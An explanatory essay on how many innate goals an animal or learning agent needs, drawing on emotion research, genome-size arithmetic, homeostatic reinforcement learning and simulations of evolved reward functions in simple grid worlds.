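The main argument for a short list of innate goals is that learning can add others. An innate liking for sweetness can give value to the sight of a fruit, the tree it grows on and the money that buys it. Hull used this idea to derive all motivation from a few bodily needs, including hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. His list was too short because it left out exploration. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new, and that hungry rats sometimes explore rather than eat. Even with exploration added, the list is still short.

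One general reward for exploring may not be enough. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers all-purpose rewards that an agent can calculate from its own observations, and concludes that each fails in characteristic ways but that some can make up for the failures of others. For example, an agent rewarded for surprise may get stuck watching random static on a screen, because the static never stops being surprising. A reward for learning progress would avoid this.

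The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list looks much shorter than Rolls's. He stimulated circuits in mammals' brains and identified seven emotional systems, which he called SEEKING, LUST, FEAR, RAGE, PANIC-GRIEF, CARE and PLAY. But his full list is well over seven, because these systems leave out two other categories of feeling, as Solms (2019) explains in *Commentary on Edmund Rolls*. One concerns bodily needs, such as hunger, fatigue and suffocation, and the other contains responses such as pain, surprise and disgust.

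The two lists also count different things. Solms uses "reward" for a feeling, not its cause. If someone climbs a tree to escape a predator, the reward on his account is feeling safe, not the branch. Snakes and threatening faces can then share one FEAR system, while Rolls gives them separate entries. Solms also thinks mammals form social hierarchies through play, so some of the appeal of status might belong under PLAY. If several unlearned triggers lead to one feeling, Rolls and Panksepp could agree on the facts and still give different totals.

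The size of the genome might seem to favour a short list of innate goals. Anthony Zador (2019) compared the information in human DNA with the amount needed to describe the brain's wiring. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. If the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, naming the target of each connection takes about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would then need 3.7 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

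Genes therefore can't specify the brain connection by connection, but this hardly limits the number of goals. If a goal took 100,000 bits to specify, a hundred goals would use less than 0.2% of the genome's capacity. Nobody knows how many bits a goal actually takes, but the number would have to be enormous for a hundred goals to be too many. Zador argued that animals depend heavily on innate wiring, which the genome builds from compact rules. Rolls argues that limited genetic information favors innate goals, because specifying a goal should take less of it than specifying every movement that might reach the goal.

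### Does an agent with one drive have one goal?

Homeostasis means keeping bodily conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring the most reward over time. They borrow Hull's word "drive" for the body's overall distance from its set points, and they define reward as a reduction in that distance. For an animal with two needs, a simple version is:

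*drive = √(energy deficit² + water deficit²)*

*reward = drive before − drive after*

Suppose an animal lacks 6 units of energy and 8 of water. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. It can then do one of these things:

| Action | Energy deficit | Water deficit | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink 4 units | 6 | 4 | 7.21 | 2.79 |
| Eat 4 units | 2 | 8 | 8.25 | 1.75 |
| Drink 20 units | 6 | 12 too much | 13.42 | −3.42 |

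Drinking 4 units is the best of the three. Eating 4 units would then bring a reward of 2.74, while drinking another 4 would bring only 1.21, so the animal should switch to food. Thirst also reduces the reward from eating. If the animal had not been thirsty, eating 4 units would have reduced its drive from 6 to 2, a reward of 4 instead of 1.75. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that real needs interfere with each other in this way, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reducing the appetite for phosphorus.

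(Their full model uses adjustable powers in place of the square and the square root. This makes a meal worth more to a hungrier animal even when it has no other need, which the simple version does not.)

In one sense this animal has a single goal, to reduce its drive. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when an agent discounts later rewards, maximizing its total reward also minimizes its total deviation from the set points, discounted the same way. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are then the same objective. But an animal with a hundred set points would also have one goal in this sense, so counting goals this way doesn't show what genes have to specify.

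In Rolls's sense, the animal has two goals. It will work for water when it lacks only water and for food when it lacks only food, and either one could lose its value while the other kept it. The formula for drive combines the two needs, but both are still necessary. Without the water term, an animal that lacked only water would have a drive of zero and would die of thirst.

The same applies to the idea that organisms have only one goal, to avoid surprising states. Keramati and Gutkin show that drive can be equivalent to surprise if the states an organism usually occupies are the ones near its set points. For a fish, being on land is surprising. But to calculate which states are surprising for its species, a brain needs information about temperature, water, salt and everything else that matters, so the single goal still depends on all of these variables.

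The model weakens one argument for many innate goals. In a simulation, agents with no information about which states were dangerous could raise or lower an internal quantity one unit at a time. Each agent started at 30, and the set point was 0. Over 1,500 steps, none of the 100,000 agents got further than 61 from the set point. Long runs of bad choices were unlikely, and each step away from the set point was punishing, so the agents learned to turn back. An animal therefore doesn't need to experience a fatal temperature to learn to avoid it, as long as getting too hot becomes steadily more unpleasant. This doesn't help with snakes, because a single bite can kill a healthy animal.

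The agent also needs more than set points. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate at once how much a food will reduce its drive. Evolution or learning could supply this estimate. If evolution does, the animal needs an innate value for sweetness as well as a set point for energy. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin as an overestimate of how much it will reduce the drive.

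They also use this idea to explain why thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. However, mice will press a lever for sugar delivered to the stomach, so the estimate can't come from taste and smell alone.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add what is in effect another primary reward to their original formula. The animal gets a fixed bonus for very tasty food, even when its drive doesn't fall. Simulated animals with this bonus settled above their set point for energy.

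Other researchers have extended the model to salt appetite (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*) and to diet over longer periods (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*). The model is harder to apply to the appeal of a baby's cute face, which has no obvious set point.

### Letting rewards evolve

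Computer simulations can test which goals natural selection would produce, at least in very simple worlds. David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) created a grid containing plants, trees, walls, predators and simulated animals. Each animal inherited two small neural networks. An action network chose its movements and changed as the animal learned. An evaluation network scored whatever the animal sensed and stayed fixed for life. If the score rose after a movement, the animal became more likely to repeat it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how evolution set the starting weights of both networks.

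No one programmed these animals to score plants as good or predators as bad. Those that inherited useful scores survived and reproduced more. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. In one population that lasted much longer, inherited evaluations seemed to matter most early on and inherited actions later. When an environment stays the same for long enough, natural selection can make the right action innate, and the goal that animals once needed to learn it becomes less important.

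Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked more directly which reward is best. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of four connected rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations varied between simulated worlds. The agent's fitness, the simulation's stand-in for reproductive success, depended only on eating, but it could not eat while thirsty, and thirst returned at random after each drink.

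Researchers tested 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent. Although fitness depended only on eating, every reward that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little. The agents had to learn the way to the water themselves, because it changed from world to world.

In a second world, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than being hungry. Agents with this reward opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps, which looks a lot like play, and were ready when the food appeared.

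The 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues adds the most dramatic result. An agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could not see it from a distance. The agent planned its route using what it had learned, but it wrongly assumed that its current view told it everything it needed to know. It also didn't remember which corridors it had just checked, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. One possible reward encouraged it to do things it had not done recently:

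*novelty reward = 1 − 1 ÷ (steps since the agent last took this action in this place)*

An action last taken 2 steps ago earned 0.5, and one last taken 10 steps ago earned 0.9. The researchers compared different combinations of this reward with a reward for eating, over lives of 10,000 steps:

| What the agent found rewarding | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
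| Eating and, with a much larger weight, actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one rewarded for nothing. The novelty reward made up for the agent's bad memory by sending it to places it had not visited for a while. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked should need this reward much less. The best goals for an agent therefore depend on its weaknesses as well as its needs.

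We can't infer from these simulations how many goals evolution would produce in a richer world, because the researchers chose what the rewards could depend on. The worm-eating agent could not have evolved three goals because the researchers made only two available. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot study in which evolution adjusted a reward that controlled exploration, but there too researchers wrote the other rewards by hand. Some of the simulation results also depend on details of the learning method. In the first two worlds, a small penalty for ordinary hunger helped the agent partly because it made untried actions look better than familiar ones.

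### Separate learners for separate needs

An agent with many needs could use one learner for all of them or a separate learner for each. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) compared the two designs in simulated agents that had to keep several bodily quantities near their set points by finding different resources. In the first design, a single learner was trained to maximise one combined reward. In the second, each learner scored the possible actions for its own need, and the agent took the action with the highest total score.

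The group of learners did better overall and coped better when the environment changed. Its advantage grew with the number of needs. It also explored more without a reward for exploring, because when one learner's need was urgent, the whole agent went to places that the other learners would not have chosen.

One reason for the advantage is that separate learners have less to learn. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* notes that a single learner's work grows exponentially with the number of things it must take into account. Suppose each need has ten levels, from satisfied to desperate. With four needs, a single learner faces 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, while four separate learners, one for each need, face ten levels each, or 40 in all.

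Separate learning has a weakness when needs interact. In the world where thirst prevented eating, a learner that sensed only hunger could not learn why eating sometimes failed.

These results support Rolls's view that rewards should stay separate while an animal learns about them. But the agent still uses a common currency when it chooses, because it adds up the learners' scores. The experiment shows that keeping the values of different needs apart can make learning easier. It doesn't show that having more goals is better, because both kinds of agent had the same needs.

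### What the number depends on

In principle, an agent might need only one innate goal. Singh and colleagues accept that the simple reward for eating would be enough in some of their worlds if the agent lived long enough and could learn everything relevant. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about how many descendants they have. Such a person would eat and have sex because they knew that doing so leads to descendants. Real animals don't understand the world this well, so they benefit from valuing eating and sex directly.

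How many innate goals an animal needs depends partly on how long it lives and how fast it learns. Suppose it takes 20 days of poor feeding to learn that some resource matters. Those 20 days are a fifth of a 100-day life but only 1% of a 2,000-day life, so an innate reward for that resource would help the short-lived animal much more. But if an animal dies after three days without the resource, even the longer-lived animal needs the innate reward or a parent that provides the resource.

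The number of innate goals an agent needs also depends on how its world varies. If red berries are food in one valley and poison in the next, an inherited liking for them will often be harmful, and it is better to learn whether to eat them. If the right movement is always the same, a reflex may be enough. An innate goal is most useful when the same outcome is good everywhere but the way to reach it keeps changing, as with water in the first of Singh's worlds.

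The list of innate goals an agent needs may never stop changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out that when other agents are also learning, the behaviour that works best keeps changing, and so does the best reward. This probably matters more for social rewards than for thirst.

Humans live a long time, learn well and have parents who can keep us away from cliffs and snakes until we learn to avoid them, so we should need fewer innate goals. But we also depend on others for far longer than most animals do, which may have given us social rewards that a solitary animal would not need.

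The simulations suggest that an agent with a short life and limited abilities does better with more goals than fitness alone would imply, and the genome is large enough to encode a great many. But all the arguments here are compatible with 30, 100 or 300 goals, so they don't settle the number.
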